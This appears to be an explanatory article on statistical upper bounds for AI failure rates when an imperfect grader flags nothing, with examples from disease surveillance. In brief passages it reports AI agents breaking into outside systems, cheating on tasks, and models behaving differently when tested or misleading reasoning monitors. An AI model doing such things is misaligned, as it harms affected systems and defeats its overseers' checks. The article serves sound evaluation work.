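# Upper bounds on failure rates when an imperfect grader flags nothing

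## What does a run with zero flags show if the grader misses nothing?

A zero-event upper bound is a limit on how often something happens, calculated from a series of trials in which it never happened. Surgeons use such bounds for complications they have not yet seen, and engineers use them for parts that have not yet broken. People who test AI systems now use them too, because a system that shows no harmful behaviour in a test may never misbehave, or may misbehave too rarely for the test to catch it.

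Few evaluators can read thousands of an AI system's outputs by hand, so they usually pass them to a grader, an automated judge or classifier that marks each output as a failure or not. This complicates testing because graders make mistakes.

Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 prompts at random from the kind of use that matters, collects one output for each from an AI system, and runs a grader on every output. The grader flags any output it judges to be a failure, and in this run it flags nothing. The evaluator had earlier tested the grader on a validation set of 50 known failures, and it caught 45 of them. The evaluator now wants to know how often the system could still be failing.

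The failure rate θ is the true probability that an output from the tested distribution is a failure. The grader's sensitivity s is the probability that it flags a failure, estimated at roughly 90% from its 45 catches out of 50. Its false-positive rate f is the probability that it flags an output that is fine. The evaluator wants a 95% upper bound on θ, which is a limit computed by a procedure whose result falls below the true rate in at most 5% of uses. The easiest case is a perfect grader, with s = 1 and f = 0, because zero flags then mean zero failures in the run, and the bound takes a few lines of algebra.

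### The exact bound and the rule of three

Suppose every output fails with probability θ, independently of the others. One output passes with probability 1 − θ, and all n of them pass with probability (1 − θ)^n. If θ were 1%, a clean run of 3,000 would have a chance of about one in 12 trillion, so the clean run rules out 1% very firmly. If θ were 0.01%, the chance would be 74%, and a clean run would be no surprise at all. The bound sits where the chance has fallen to exactly 5%:

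(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, which gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3,000 this is 0.0998%, or about one output in a thousand.

Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is very nearly −θ, so θ is about 2.996/n, which is usually rounded to 3/n. Both approximations raise the result, so 3/n slightly overstates the bound. At n = 20 it gives 15%, where the exact answer is 13.9%, and at n = 3,000 both round to 0.100%. By this rule, a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many clean outputs.

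The exact formula is the zero-failure case of an interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The shortcut, known as the rule of three, became well known through a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal JAMA. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), their main point was that observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. The usual textbook margin of error can mislead people into that conclusion. It is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed rate, so with no events it is zero however few patients the doctor has seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some were claiming series of operations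 with no deaths or even no complications.

AI evaluators now apply the same arithmetic. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates for public safety benchmarks that zero harmful outputs on 520 prompts bound the rate at 0.57%, and zero on 2,100 bound it at 0.14%. Getting the bound below 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean trials, just under the 3,000 outputs in the example. Such narrow margins are common because evaluators choose n to clear a target. An experiment in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) used 299 test inputs because 299 passes with no failures put the lower bound on reliability at 99.0031%, just over 99%. One failure would have lowered the bound to 98.4%, and keeping it above 99% with one failure would take 473 inputs.

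Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They use the two-sided version of the interval, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. With no harmful answers, the upper limit becomes 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, which for 3,000 outputs would be 0.12%. Anyone comparing published bounds should check which version the evaluators used. In their experiments, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, but the upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28% because the budget was about a thousand tokens per setting. By their formula, that corresponds to about 95 short answers at best and 11 at worst.

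They then used an algorithm that searches the tree of possible continuations for harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds. For a small Llama model and a prompt about making a bomb, sampling had found no harmful answers, but the search found some with a combined probability of up to 6 in 10 million. The true rate in that setting was therefore above zero, but the sampling bound allowed anything up to 4.9%, and the clean sample doesn't show where in that range the rate lies.

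### What the 95% refers to

The 95% attached to the 0.10% bound is the long-run success rate of the procedure over repeated samples, whatever the true failure rate is. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* takes this definition from the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Statisticians call this success rate the procedure's coverage. The calculation does not support the claim that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 0.10%.

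A 95% upper bound is wrong in at most 5% of all runs, but it can be wrong in every run with zero flags. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 systems on 3,000 outputs each, and every system has a true failure rate of 0.2%. About two or three runs will have no failures, and each of them will give an upper bound of 0.10%, which is too low. Runs with exactly one failure also give a bound that is too low, 0.16% by the general Clopper-Pearson formula, while runs with more failures give bounds above the true rate. In total, about 17 of the 1,000 bounds will be wrong, well within the 50 that a 95% confidence level allows.

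Turning the bound into a probability about this particular system also requires a prior distribution, which is a view, held before the test, of how common different failure rates are. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* makes this point about confidence intervals in general. Reading the bound as such a probability without a prior is a mistake so widespread that even people who test for it have made it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, cites a 1999 study by Ferrill and colleagues that presented a version of the wrong reading as the correct answer.

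The guarantee also applies only to the procedure the evaluator actually follows. Someone who discards a run with failures and tries again with a fresh sample is using a different procedure. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a single run of 3,000 has no failures about 5% of the time, but at least one of ten such runs has no failures about 40% of the time.

Testing for many kinds of failure at once raises a similar problem, since each bound has its own chance of being wrong. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided test against a threshold. For a clean run, this amounts to checking whether the bound falls below the threshold. When there are several capabilities, they apply standard corrections. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of claims.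 With ten failure types and a clean run of 3,000 for each, each bound must rise from 0.10% to 0.18% for all ten to hold jointly at the original confidence level. They also find that several widely cited negative findings about AI capabilities rest on too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

### Outputs that resemble each other

The factor (1 − θ)^n is the product of each output's chance of not failing, so it is correct only if the outputs are independent. Often they aren't. For example, an evaluator with few prompts may sample each one many times, and a prompt that causes one failure will probably cause another.

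Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. If the evaluator collects c outputs per prompt, and outputs to the same prompt have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (c − 1)ρ. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent outputs that would carry the same information. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, reports a correlation of 0.258 with 20 responses per prompt. This gives a design effect of 5.90, so its 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of about 407.

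Suppose, then, that the 3,000 clean outputs had come from 150 prompts with 20 outputs each. Feeding the effective sample size into the exact formula gives these bounds:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1,034 | 0.29% |
| 0.258 | 5.9 | 508 | 0.59% |
| 1 | 20.0 | 150 | 2.0% |

Kaur warns that this substitution is a heuristic, because the design effect describes variances and the zero-failure formula needs the probability of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial model, which draws each prompt's failure probability from a beta distribution, gives that probability directly. For the 150 prompts with ρ = 0.258, the model's bound is about 0.31%, so the substitution overstates the bound by nearly a factor of two. Both bounds are still at least three times the naive one.

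A harder problem is that the evaluator can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because correlation shows up as clusters of failures and a clean run has no failures. They have to take a value from other data, and it is not obvious which data would be similar enough. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) has some indirect evidence. One Llama model answered each safety prompt 20 times under different random seeds and temperatures, and a single answer matched the majority verdict on 92.5% of prompts. That suggests a repeated prompt mostly repeats the earlier result. The 92.5% figure is not an estimate of ρ, though, since a model that refused nearly everything would show high agreement with no correlation.

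The cautious alternative is to count prompts instead of outputs. If 150 independently drawn prompts each yield 20 clean outputs, the bound of 2.0% holds whatever ρ is, because the share of prompts that would produce at least one failure in 20 tries is at least the failure rate per output. The 299-input experiment likewise counts inputs. Each input contains about 43,700 events for the model to read, some 13 million in total, but errors within an input may depend on each other. An input therefore passes only if the model reads every event correctly, and n is 299.

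The choice of unit can change the bound considerably. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports a check that found no false alarms across 20 components, which gives a bound of 13.9%. Splitting the same components by operating regime gives 0 out of 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but the protocol uses the larger figure for its formal verdict and treats the smaller one as descriptive. The problem is most extreme when human or automated attackers adapt their prompts as they go. Kaur argues that an expert who issues a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run only one trial.

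### Outputs from the wrong distribution

Even if the outputs are independent, the bound applies only to the distribution the evaluator sampled, which may differ from what users send in deployment. Kaur shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that all of a system's failures occur on a type of prompt that makes up a tiny fraction of the test distribution and nearly all of real traffic. The test will almost certainly find no failures, but the system will fail constantly in use. Without some assumption that links the two distributions, a clean test places no upper limit on the deployment failure rate. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it breaks the link even if the prompts match perfectly.

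Each of Nazeri and colleagues' bounds covers only a single prompt at a single temperature setting, as they acknowledge. In the 3,000-output example, however, the evaluator drew the prompts at random from the use that matters, so the 0.10% bound applies to that use as long as it stays the same.

### From flags to failures

All of this arithmetic concerns failures, but the evaluator has only a count of the grader's flags. Nazeri and colleagues handle the difference by assuming a "safety oracle" that labels any answer as harmful or harmless, which they describe as standard for offline evaluation. In their experiments on explosives, the oracle was a list of three chemical names, so an answer that gave a chemical only by its formula would count as harmless. Their bounds are sound for harm as the oracle defines it, which may differ from harm as a reader would judge it.

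Real searches miss things. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how an automated search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts had found three incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and a later scan of that set found a fourth incident. Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they would have missed the most serious of the four incidents because the reasoning led them to treat the target as a simulation.

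For the evaluator with 3,000 unflagged outputs, (1 − θ)^n is the probability of zero failures. It equals the probability of zero flags only if the grader catches every failure, and this grader missed 5 of the 50 known failures. If its sensitivity were exactly 90%, dividing the bound by 0.9 would correct it, but 50 examples are too few to estimate the sensitivity that precisely.

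## How does the bound change when the grader misses a known share of failures?

Suppose for now that the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity s exactly. If the grader never flags an output that is fine, an output goes unflagged either because it is fine, which has probability 1 − θ, or because it is a failure that the grader misses, which has probability θ(1 − s). These add up to 1 − θs, so the chance of no flags in n outputs is (1 − θs)^n.

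This is the perfect-grader formula with θs in place of θ. A zero-flag result therefore limits θs, the rate at which flags occur, and dividing by s gives the limit on the failure rate:

θ = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s, or about 3/(ns).

For 3,000 outputs and a sensitivity of 0.9, the bound is 0.111%, compared with 0.100% for a perfect grader. If the true rate were 0.111%, then on average a run would contain 3.3 failures and the grader would flag three of them. About one run in twenty would have no flags.

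Flags occur at rate θs even if the grader catches some kinds of failure more often than others, as long as s is its average catch rate over the failures this system produces, weighted by how often the system produces each kind. For example, the grader could catch every bomb recipe and miss all the bad medical advice.

### How fast the bound widens

The formula gives these bounds for 3,000 outputs and no flags. The last column shows how many unflagged outputs the evaluator would need to match the perfect grader's bound of 0.10%.

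| Sensitivity | 95% upper bound | Outputs needed for 0.10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 6,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.50% | 15,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.0% | 60,000 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 3,000,000 |

The bound is proportional to 1/s, so halving the sensitivity s always doubles it. The effect of losing a fixed amount of sensitivity depends on the starting value. A drop from 1 to 0.9 adds about 0.01 percentage points to the bound, while a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.5, which is 45 times as much. A small error in s therefore changes the bound much more when the grader is poor than when it is good.

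Fukuda, Seyama and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in healthcare workers at a frontline hospital in Tokyo*, tested 4,147 staff for antibodies and found 14 positives, which gave an upper limit of 0.57% on prevalence. When they assumed that the test caught only 90% of past infections, the limit rose to 0.63%, and at 80% it rose to 0.71%. These are the original limit divided by 0.9 and 0.8, so the scaling for zero positives also holds approximately when there are a few.

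In *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, Riley, Atchison and colleagues (2021) planned a large COVID-19 survey in England. They assumed a swab sensitivity of 65%, down from about 70% in clinics, because people would be swabbing themselves at home. They calculated that 476 negative swabs from one local area would exclude a prevalence above 1.2%, which matches the two-sided limit of about 3.7/n divided by 0.65. With a perfect swab, the limit would be 0.8%.

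At the bottom of the table, the bound rules out no failure rate. With a sensitivity of 0.001, a system that failed on every output would get three flags in 3,000 on average, and about 5% of the time it would get none. At lower sensitivities, the formula returns more than 100%. The threshold is a sensitivity of roughly 3/n, so for a run of 100 outputs the bound is already uninformative when the grader's sensitivity is about 3%.

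### The same problem in cattle

Vets faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. A country that wants to export cattle may have to show that its herds are free of some disease, using tests that miss some infected animals. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, criticized most earlier surveys for assuming a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Their formula allows for imperfect tests and finite populations.

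The surveyors choose a "design prevalence", a low level of infection that they want to rule out. They rule it out if, at that prevalence, the survey would have less than a 5% chance of finding no positives. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe this as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". An upper bound is the lowest design prevalence that the survey rules out.

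The formulas match as well. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives the design prevalence that a clean sample of n can exclude, which is the expression above with s as the sensitivity of the test. *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2025) quotes an older version that vets use to plan surveys, in which the sample size is 2.996 divided by the product of sensitivity and prevalence.

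In AI evaluation, the finite size of the population matters mainly when auditing a fixed log, because evaluators can otherwise usually generate as many outputs as they like. Suppose the 3,000 outputs were a random sample from a log of 10,000, and the evaluator wants a bound for that log alone. Sergeant approximates the chance of no flags as (1 − sn/N)^d, where s is the grader's sensitivity, n is the sample size, N is the size of the log and d is the number of failures in it. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the chance is 5.9% for nine failures and 4.3% for ten. The evaluator can therefore rule out ten or more failures at 95% confidence, so the bound is nine failures, or 0.09% of the log. If they graded all 10,000 outputs and still saw no flags, they could rule out two or more failures but not one, because the grader would miss a single failure 10% of the time.

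### Why correcting the estimate doesn't work

Epidemiologists also have a standard way to correct the observed share of positives, and AI evaluators have begun to borrow it. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Flags come from failures that the grader catches and from fine outputs that it flags by mistake, so the flag rate p is

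p = θs + (1 − θ)f.

Solving for θ gives θ = (p − f)/(s − f).

In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.1%, so about seven of the 12 positives were probably false. Correcting for the test's errors gives a prevalence of 2.4%.

If s equals f, the formula divides by zero. A grader that flags failures and fine outputs equally often gives no information about how many failures there are. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which studies the correction for language-model graders, warns that the correction also becomes unstable when s − f is small.

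When the grader flags nothing, p is zero. If f is also zero, the corrected estimate is zero divided by s, which is zero whatever the grader's sensitivity. The usual standard error is zero too, because one part of it is proportional to p(1 − p) and the other, which allows for uncertainty in the sensitivity, is proportional to the square of the estimate. An evaluator who follows the textbook procedure will report a failure rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, even if the grader catches only one failure in a hundred.

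If f is above zero, the estimate is negative. It can also be negative when there are flags, if the evaluator has overestimated f. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity (1 − f) for one film catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, restricts corrected rates to between 0 and 1. This is reasonable for its own data, where the grader flags too much, but it would always give 0% when there are no flags.

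The correction for missed failures applies to the upper bound on the flag rate, not to the estimate. The flag rate for the 3,000 outputs could be as high as 0.0998%, and dividing that by s, the share of failures the grader catches, gives the bound on the failure rate in the table.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) are more pessimistic in *Catching One in Five*, arguing that someone who sees only a 0% flag rate cannot bound the true failure rate at all without independent human data. They studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. The automated gate that decides whether the agent passes flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. They point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover those defects from a flag rate of zero.

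This is right about the estimate and about their gate, but a lack of flags does not by itself rule out a bound. If people had separately established that the gate catches 20% of bad conversations, 100 conversations with no flags would bound the rate at about 15%, which is weak but still excludes a good deal. Their gate caught none of the 23 known defects, so its sensitivity could be zero, and no number of unflagged conversations would then give a bound.

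### False positives

So far the grader has never flagged an output that was fine. Real graders do, and the full formula allows for it. Michael, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions*, give the probability of any number of positives from an imperfect test. For zero positives, in the notation used here, it becomes

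(1 − f − θ(s − f))^n.

Setting the probability of seeing no flags to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate of (u − f)/(s − f), where u is the 0.0998% limit on the flag rate, s is the share of failures the grader catches, and f is the share of non-failures it flags. With s = 0.9, the bound is 0.111% if f is ignored, 0.110% if f = 0.001%, 0.100% if f = 0.01%, and 0.055% if f = 0.05%.

Leaving out the false-positive rate f gives a bound that is either about the same or too high, which is the safe direction, because false positives can only add flags. Whatever f is, the chance of a run with no flags is at most (1 − θs)^n, so a bound that assumes f = 0 is wrong in at most 5% of runs.

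The higher the assumed false-positive rate f, the lower the bound. A worse grader can therefore give a tighter bound, and an evaluator who overstates f will get one that is too low. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* (Handali and Pawitan, 2012) gives the same warning about surveys for the pork tapeworm. If health workers underestimate their test's specificity, they may wrongly declare a region free of disease.

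A result from Michael and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They analysed surveys of Nigerian villages for lymphatic filariasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. In one village in 2007, none of 196 people tested positive. According to their transmission model, the parasite should die out below a prevalence of 0.014%. Because experts disagreed about the test's accuracy, Michael and colleagues assumed a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% each. Under those assumptions, the chance of no positive tests at the threshold prevalence was 0.000 to three decimal places, and they classified the village as free of infection.

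Almost all of that confidence comes from the assumed false positives. A test with a 5% false-positive rate should have produced about ten positives among 196 healthy people, so finding none is very unlikely at any prevalence, including zero. If the test gave no false positives, there was a 97% chance of finding no positives at the threshold prevalence, and the survey could rule out only a prevalence above 1.6%, more than 100 times the threshold. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on specificity and call them indicative. They calculate that in another village, the sample needed to declare freedom from a different worm disease grows from 123 people at 96% specificity to 650 at 99%.

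A better reading of the 196 negatives is that the assumed 5% was wrong. The same reasoning applies to the 3,000 outputs. If earlier tests had put the grader's false-positive rate at 1%, the grader should have flagged about 30 outputs by mistake even if the system never failed, so a run with no flags would be almost impossible. The formula with f included then gives a negative upper bound, which is a sign that the inputs are inconsistent.

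When a grader with a measured false-positive rate of 1% flags nothing in a large run, the most likely explanation is a broken pipeline. Perhaps the grader received empty texts, or the code that reads its verdicts counted every unreadable reply as "no failure". A less serious possibility is that the 1% was measured on unusually difficult outputs, and the grader makes fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. But then the grader may also catch a different share of failures than the 45 out of 50 it caught in testing. Setting f to zero and reporting 0.111% is cautious only if s is still 0.9 in this run. As a rough check, the evaluator can multiply n by the measured false-positive rate. If the result is well above three, a run with no flags needs an explanation before anyone calculates a bound from it.

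Surveyors with imperfect tests normally expect some positives, so they set a cut-point, the largest number of positives at which they will still conclude that the disease is absent or rare. In one of Green's examples, surveyors test 39 animals from a herd of 50 with 98% sensitivity and specificity, and they can rule out a prevalence of 10% with up to two positives. Surveys that use cut-points can need large samples. Handali and Pawitan's tapeworm test has a specificity of 96%, so 500 healthy people would produce 20 false positives on average. To be 99% confident that the prevalence is under 1%, the surveyors need fewer than 15 positives. A region with no infection would meet that standard only 15% of the time, and raising this to 80% takes about 5,000 people.

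### When people check the flags

Evaluators can deal with false flags more easily by having someone read them. If a grader produces 30 false flags in 3,000 outputs, a reviewer can check them in a morning, and if the reviewer dismisses all 30, the run has no confirmed failures. Disease surveillance commonly works this way. Meletis and colleagues explain that analysts usually assume perfect specificity because investigators follow up every positive until they confirm it or rule it out. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, sets specificity to 100% for this reason.

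Having a reviewer check the grader's flags lowers sensitivity, because the reviewer will sometimes dismiss a real failure. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from USDA APHIS, the US agency responsible for animal health, warns that a testing protocol with near-perfect specificity has reduced sensitivity, and that the sample size must account for this. Sergeant's rule for tests in series is to multiply their sensitivities. If the reviewer confirms a share r of the real failures that the grader flags, confirmed failures occur at rate θsr, and a run with no confirmed failures gives an upper bound on θ of about 3/(nsr).

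If a grader catches 90% of failures and a reviewer confirms 80% of the real failures it flags, the combined sensitivity is 0.72, and the bound for 3,000 outputs rises from 0.111% to 0.139%. If the reviewer confirms only half, the bound is 0.222%. The share r that the reviewer confirms applies only to failures the grader has flagged. These may be the more obvious ones, so the reviewer's accuracy on a general set of failures could be a poor estimate of r.

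In the running example the grader flagged nothing, so a reviewer had nothing to dismiss and the bound remains 0.111%. An evaluator can decide in advance to divide by s if there are no flags and by sr if there are flags but the reviewer dismisses every one. The combined procedure still has 95% coverage. If the true rate lies between the two bounds, the reported bound is too low only when the run has no flags, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the true rate is above both, the reported bound is too low only when the run has no confirmed failures, which also happens at most 5% of the time.

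Steps other than review can also lose failures. USDA APHIS defines sensitivity as the probability that the whole diagnostic process, including specimen collection, shipping and interpretation of the result, detects an infected animal. For an AI test, the equivalent process runs from recording the full output to counting the verdict. A failure is counted only if no step loses it, so each step multiplies the sensitivity by a number no greater than one.

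In Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent, the gate's detection rate was zero for the quality defects that reviewers were finding. The language model that graded the conversations did notice problems, and in a set of 220 conversations it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the developers had not connected its scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule, so none of the 125 notes led to a failure. On an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate had reported 121 failures, all of them cases in which the agent had not replied. A test on those cases would have shown that the gate worked, but its bound for the quality defects would still have been 100%.

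## How well is a grader's sensitivity known?

Dividing by s corrects the bound only if the value of s is right, and the evaluator has to estimate it. To do so, the evaluator collects m known failures, runs the grader on them with the same prompt and settings as the main run, and counts the k that it flags. The estimated sensitivity is k/m. In the running example, the grader caught 45 of 50 known failures, so the estimate is 0.9. The hard part is finding the failures, because a system worth testing this way rarely fails.

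### Where the known failures come from

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to have people label a random sample of the system's own outputs. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 labels yield about 10 failures, so collecting 50 failures for a validation set takes about 50,000 labels. With that many human labels, the grader is hardly needed, because if people read only 10,000 outputs and found no failures, the rule of three would bound the failure rate at 0.03%, which is lower than any bound from 3,000 graded outputs.

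Labelling only the outputs that the grader flags takes much less work, but it measures how often a flag is right and gives no information about the failures that the grader passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of safety graders, prompted four open models for harmful content in five different ways and ran a grader called StrongREJECT on the answers. People then labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, since most of the others were refusals or irrelevant text. They judged 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled answers harmful, or 22%, which is good evidence about StrongREJECT's false alarms but not about its misses. (The paper's introduction gives 6,442 labels, but the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642.) The audit then scored four other graders on the same answers, so it tested them only on failures that StrongREJECT had already caught. If graders tend to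 miss the same things, that makes the other four look more sensitive than they are.

Some evaluators label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs. This can reveal misses, but the sensitivity in such a sample can differ greatly from the sensitivity in ordinary use. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people labelled 100 responses that the grader had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. They found 99 harmful responses in the flagged group and 13 in the unflagged group. The grader caught 99 of the 112 harmful responses in this sample, or 88%, but that figure depends on the researchers' choice to make the groups the same size. If the grader flags 10% of responses in ordinary use, every 1,000 responses would contain about 99 caught failures and 117 missed ones, for a sensitivity of 46%. *ScopeBench* also sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged agent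 runs. An expert found 36 violations among the 50 flagged runs and none among the 50 unflagged runs, but by the rule of three up to 6% of all unflagged runs could still be violations.

For rare failures, then, evaluators have to look elsewhere. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post from the control team at the UK AI Security Institute, discusses graders that look for deliberate misbehaviour by AI agents. The team wants its grader to flag about 0.1% of transcripts and can't afford to read the other 99.9%, so it takes known failures from three sources:

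- Failures from real use are the most realistic, but they include only the ones somebody managed to spot.
- Failures elicited in artificial scenarios are things a model really did, in situations that may not resemble its normal work.
- For synthetic failures, researchers instruct a model to misbehave and then delete the instruction from the record. These can cover behaviour that nobody has seen yet, but they may be unrealistic.

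*MALT* (2025), a collection published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mixes these kinds. It includes 103 runs in which agents cheated on a task without prompting and 1,505 in which researchers induced the misbehaviour, mostly by instructing the model. METR found the natural cases by looking for anomalous scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", so runs in which an agent cheated without using such words and got an ordinary score were less likely to be included. METR also warns that the prompted examples are often obvious. The collection covers 21 models, so an evaluator who uses it for a new system is relying on other models' failures.

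Planting errors in correct work gives the most reliable labels, since the researcher knows exactly what is wrong. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, wrote a script that handles customer-support requests correctly, then changed one step at a time, for example so that it issued a refund without checking eligibility. This produced 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses the same method, with 416 clinical errors planted in an agent's work on medical records. However, the researcher also decides which errors occur and how often, and Mohammadi notes that the planted mix differs from the mistakes an agent makes by itself.

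### What 45 catches out of 50 can establish

Suppose for now that the 50 failures are a fair sample of the failures that matter. Even so, a grader with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would sometimes catch 45 of them by luck. The exact lower limit is the sensitivity at which a result this good would have a probability of only 2.5%. It solves

Σ C(m, i) sⁱ (1 − s)^(m − i) = 0.025, with i running from k to m.

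The limit comes from the Clopper-Pearson method again, applied to catches instead of failures. It holds with 97.5% confidence rather than 95%, which leaves half of the allowed 5% error for the zero-flag count. The table gives the limits for graders that caught 90% of the validation set and for graders that caught all of it.

| Known failures | Lower limit if the grader caught 90% | Lower limit if it caught all |
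|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

For the running example, the limit is 0.78, so the grader could be missing 22% of failures instead of 10%. The limit rises slowly as the validation set grows. A grader that caught 450 of 500 failures would have a limit of about 0.87.

When the grader catches all m failures, the sum reduces to sᵐ, and setting it equal to 0.025 gives a lower limit on sensitivity of 0.025^(1/m), or about 1 − 3.7/m. This is also a zero-event result, with misses as the events. Mohammadi reports 125 catches out of 125, with a lower limit of 0.97. Even if the grader caught all 10 failures from the 10,000 random labels, the lower limit would be only 0.69.

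*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) finds that collecting more automated verdicts, as a longer main run would, reduces the uncertainty in the flag rate but not in the grader's error rates. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), evaluations that use a language model as grader typically report a single estimate with no interval.

The limits also assume that the known failures are independent, just as the zero-flag formula assumes that outputs are. Fifty of Mohammadi's planted faults were promises that the company had never authorised, but they used only four different sentences. One grader caught 9 of the 50. It flagged one sentence all 8 times it appeared, and the other three once in 42 appearances combined. The evidence is therefore closer to four observations than to fifty.

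### How many failures do graders miss?

Many published tests of graders report accuracy first, meaning the share of all verdicts that are right, but accuracy can be high even when a grader misses many failures. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety graders on 35,508 responses to Chinese prompts that disguised a harmful request. About a fifth of the responses were unsafe, so a grader that never flagged anything would have been right about 80% of the time. WildGuard was 82% accurate but missed 77% of the unsafe responses. Even the most sensitive grader, YuFeng-XGuard, missed 36%. The reference labels came mostly from other AI models, and three experts audited samples.

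*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports the same problem with its own grader, which checks whether citations are real. The pipeline agreed with human labels 96% of the time, but that figure could not distinguish it from a grader that passes everything. On a second validation set with many more fabricated citations, the pipeline caught 57 of 73, or 78%. Part of the problem was an automatic checker that cleared some citations before the grader saw them. People reviewed 20 of those citations and found that the checker was right about only 12.

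Other tests calculate the miss rate with the wrong denominator, dividing by all responses instead of only the harmful ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives a false negative rate of 9.6%, which it describes as one violation missed in ten. This is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. The other figures it reports imply about 196 harmful responses, so the grader missed about 13% of them. *SARSteer* (2025) reports 3 misses in 500, but only 186 responses were harmful, so the miss rate is 1.6% instead of 0.6%. The error is small when failures make up a large part of the sample, but large when they are rare. With 10 failures in 1,000 outputs, a grader that missed every one would have a "false negative rate" of 1% calculated this way.

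*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studies agents that store memories of earlier tasks, reports some of the lowest miss rates. Its grader, Claude Sonnet 3.5, caught 79 of 83 unsafe responses from agents without stored memories and 175 of 177 from agents with them. It also raised many false alarms.

| Test | Failures missed | Fine outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, WildGuard | 77% | 3% |
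| Yang and colleagues, YuFeng-XGuard | 36% | 12% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 14% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memories | 5% | 5% |
| *SARSteer* | 2% | 14% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memories | 1% | 17% |

The tests differ in too many ways to rank the graders, but no grader that missed few failures also had a low false-positive rate.

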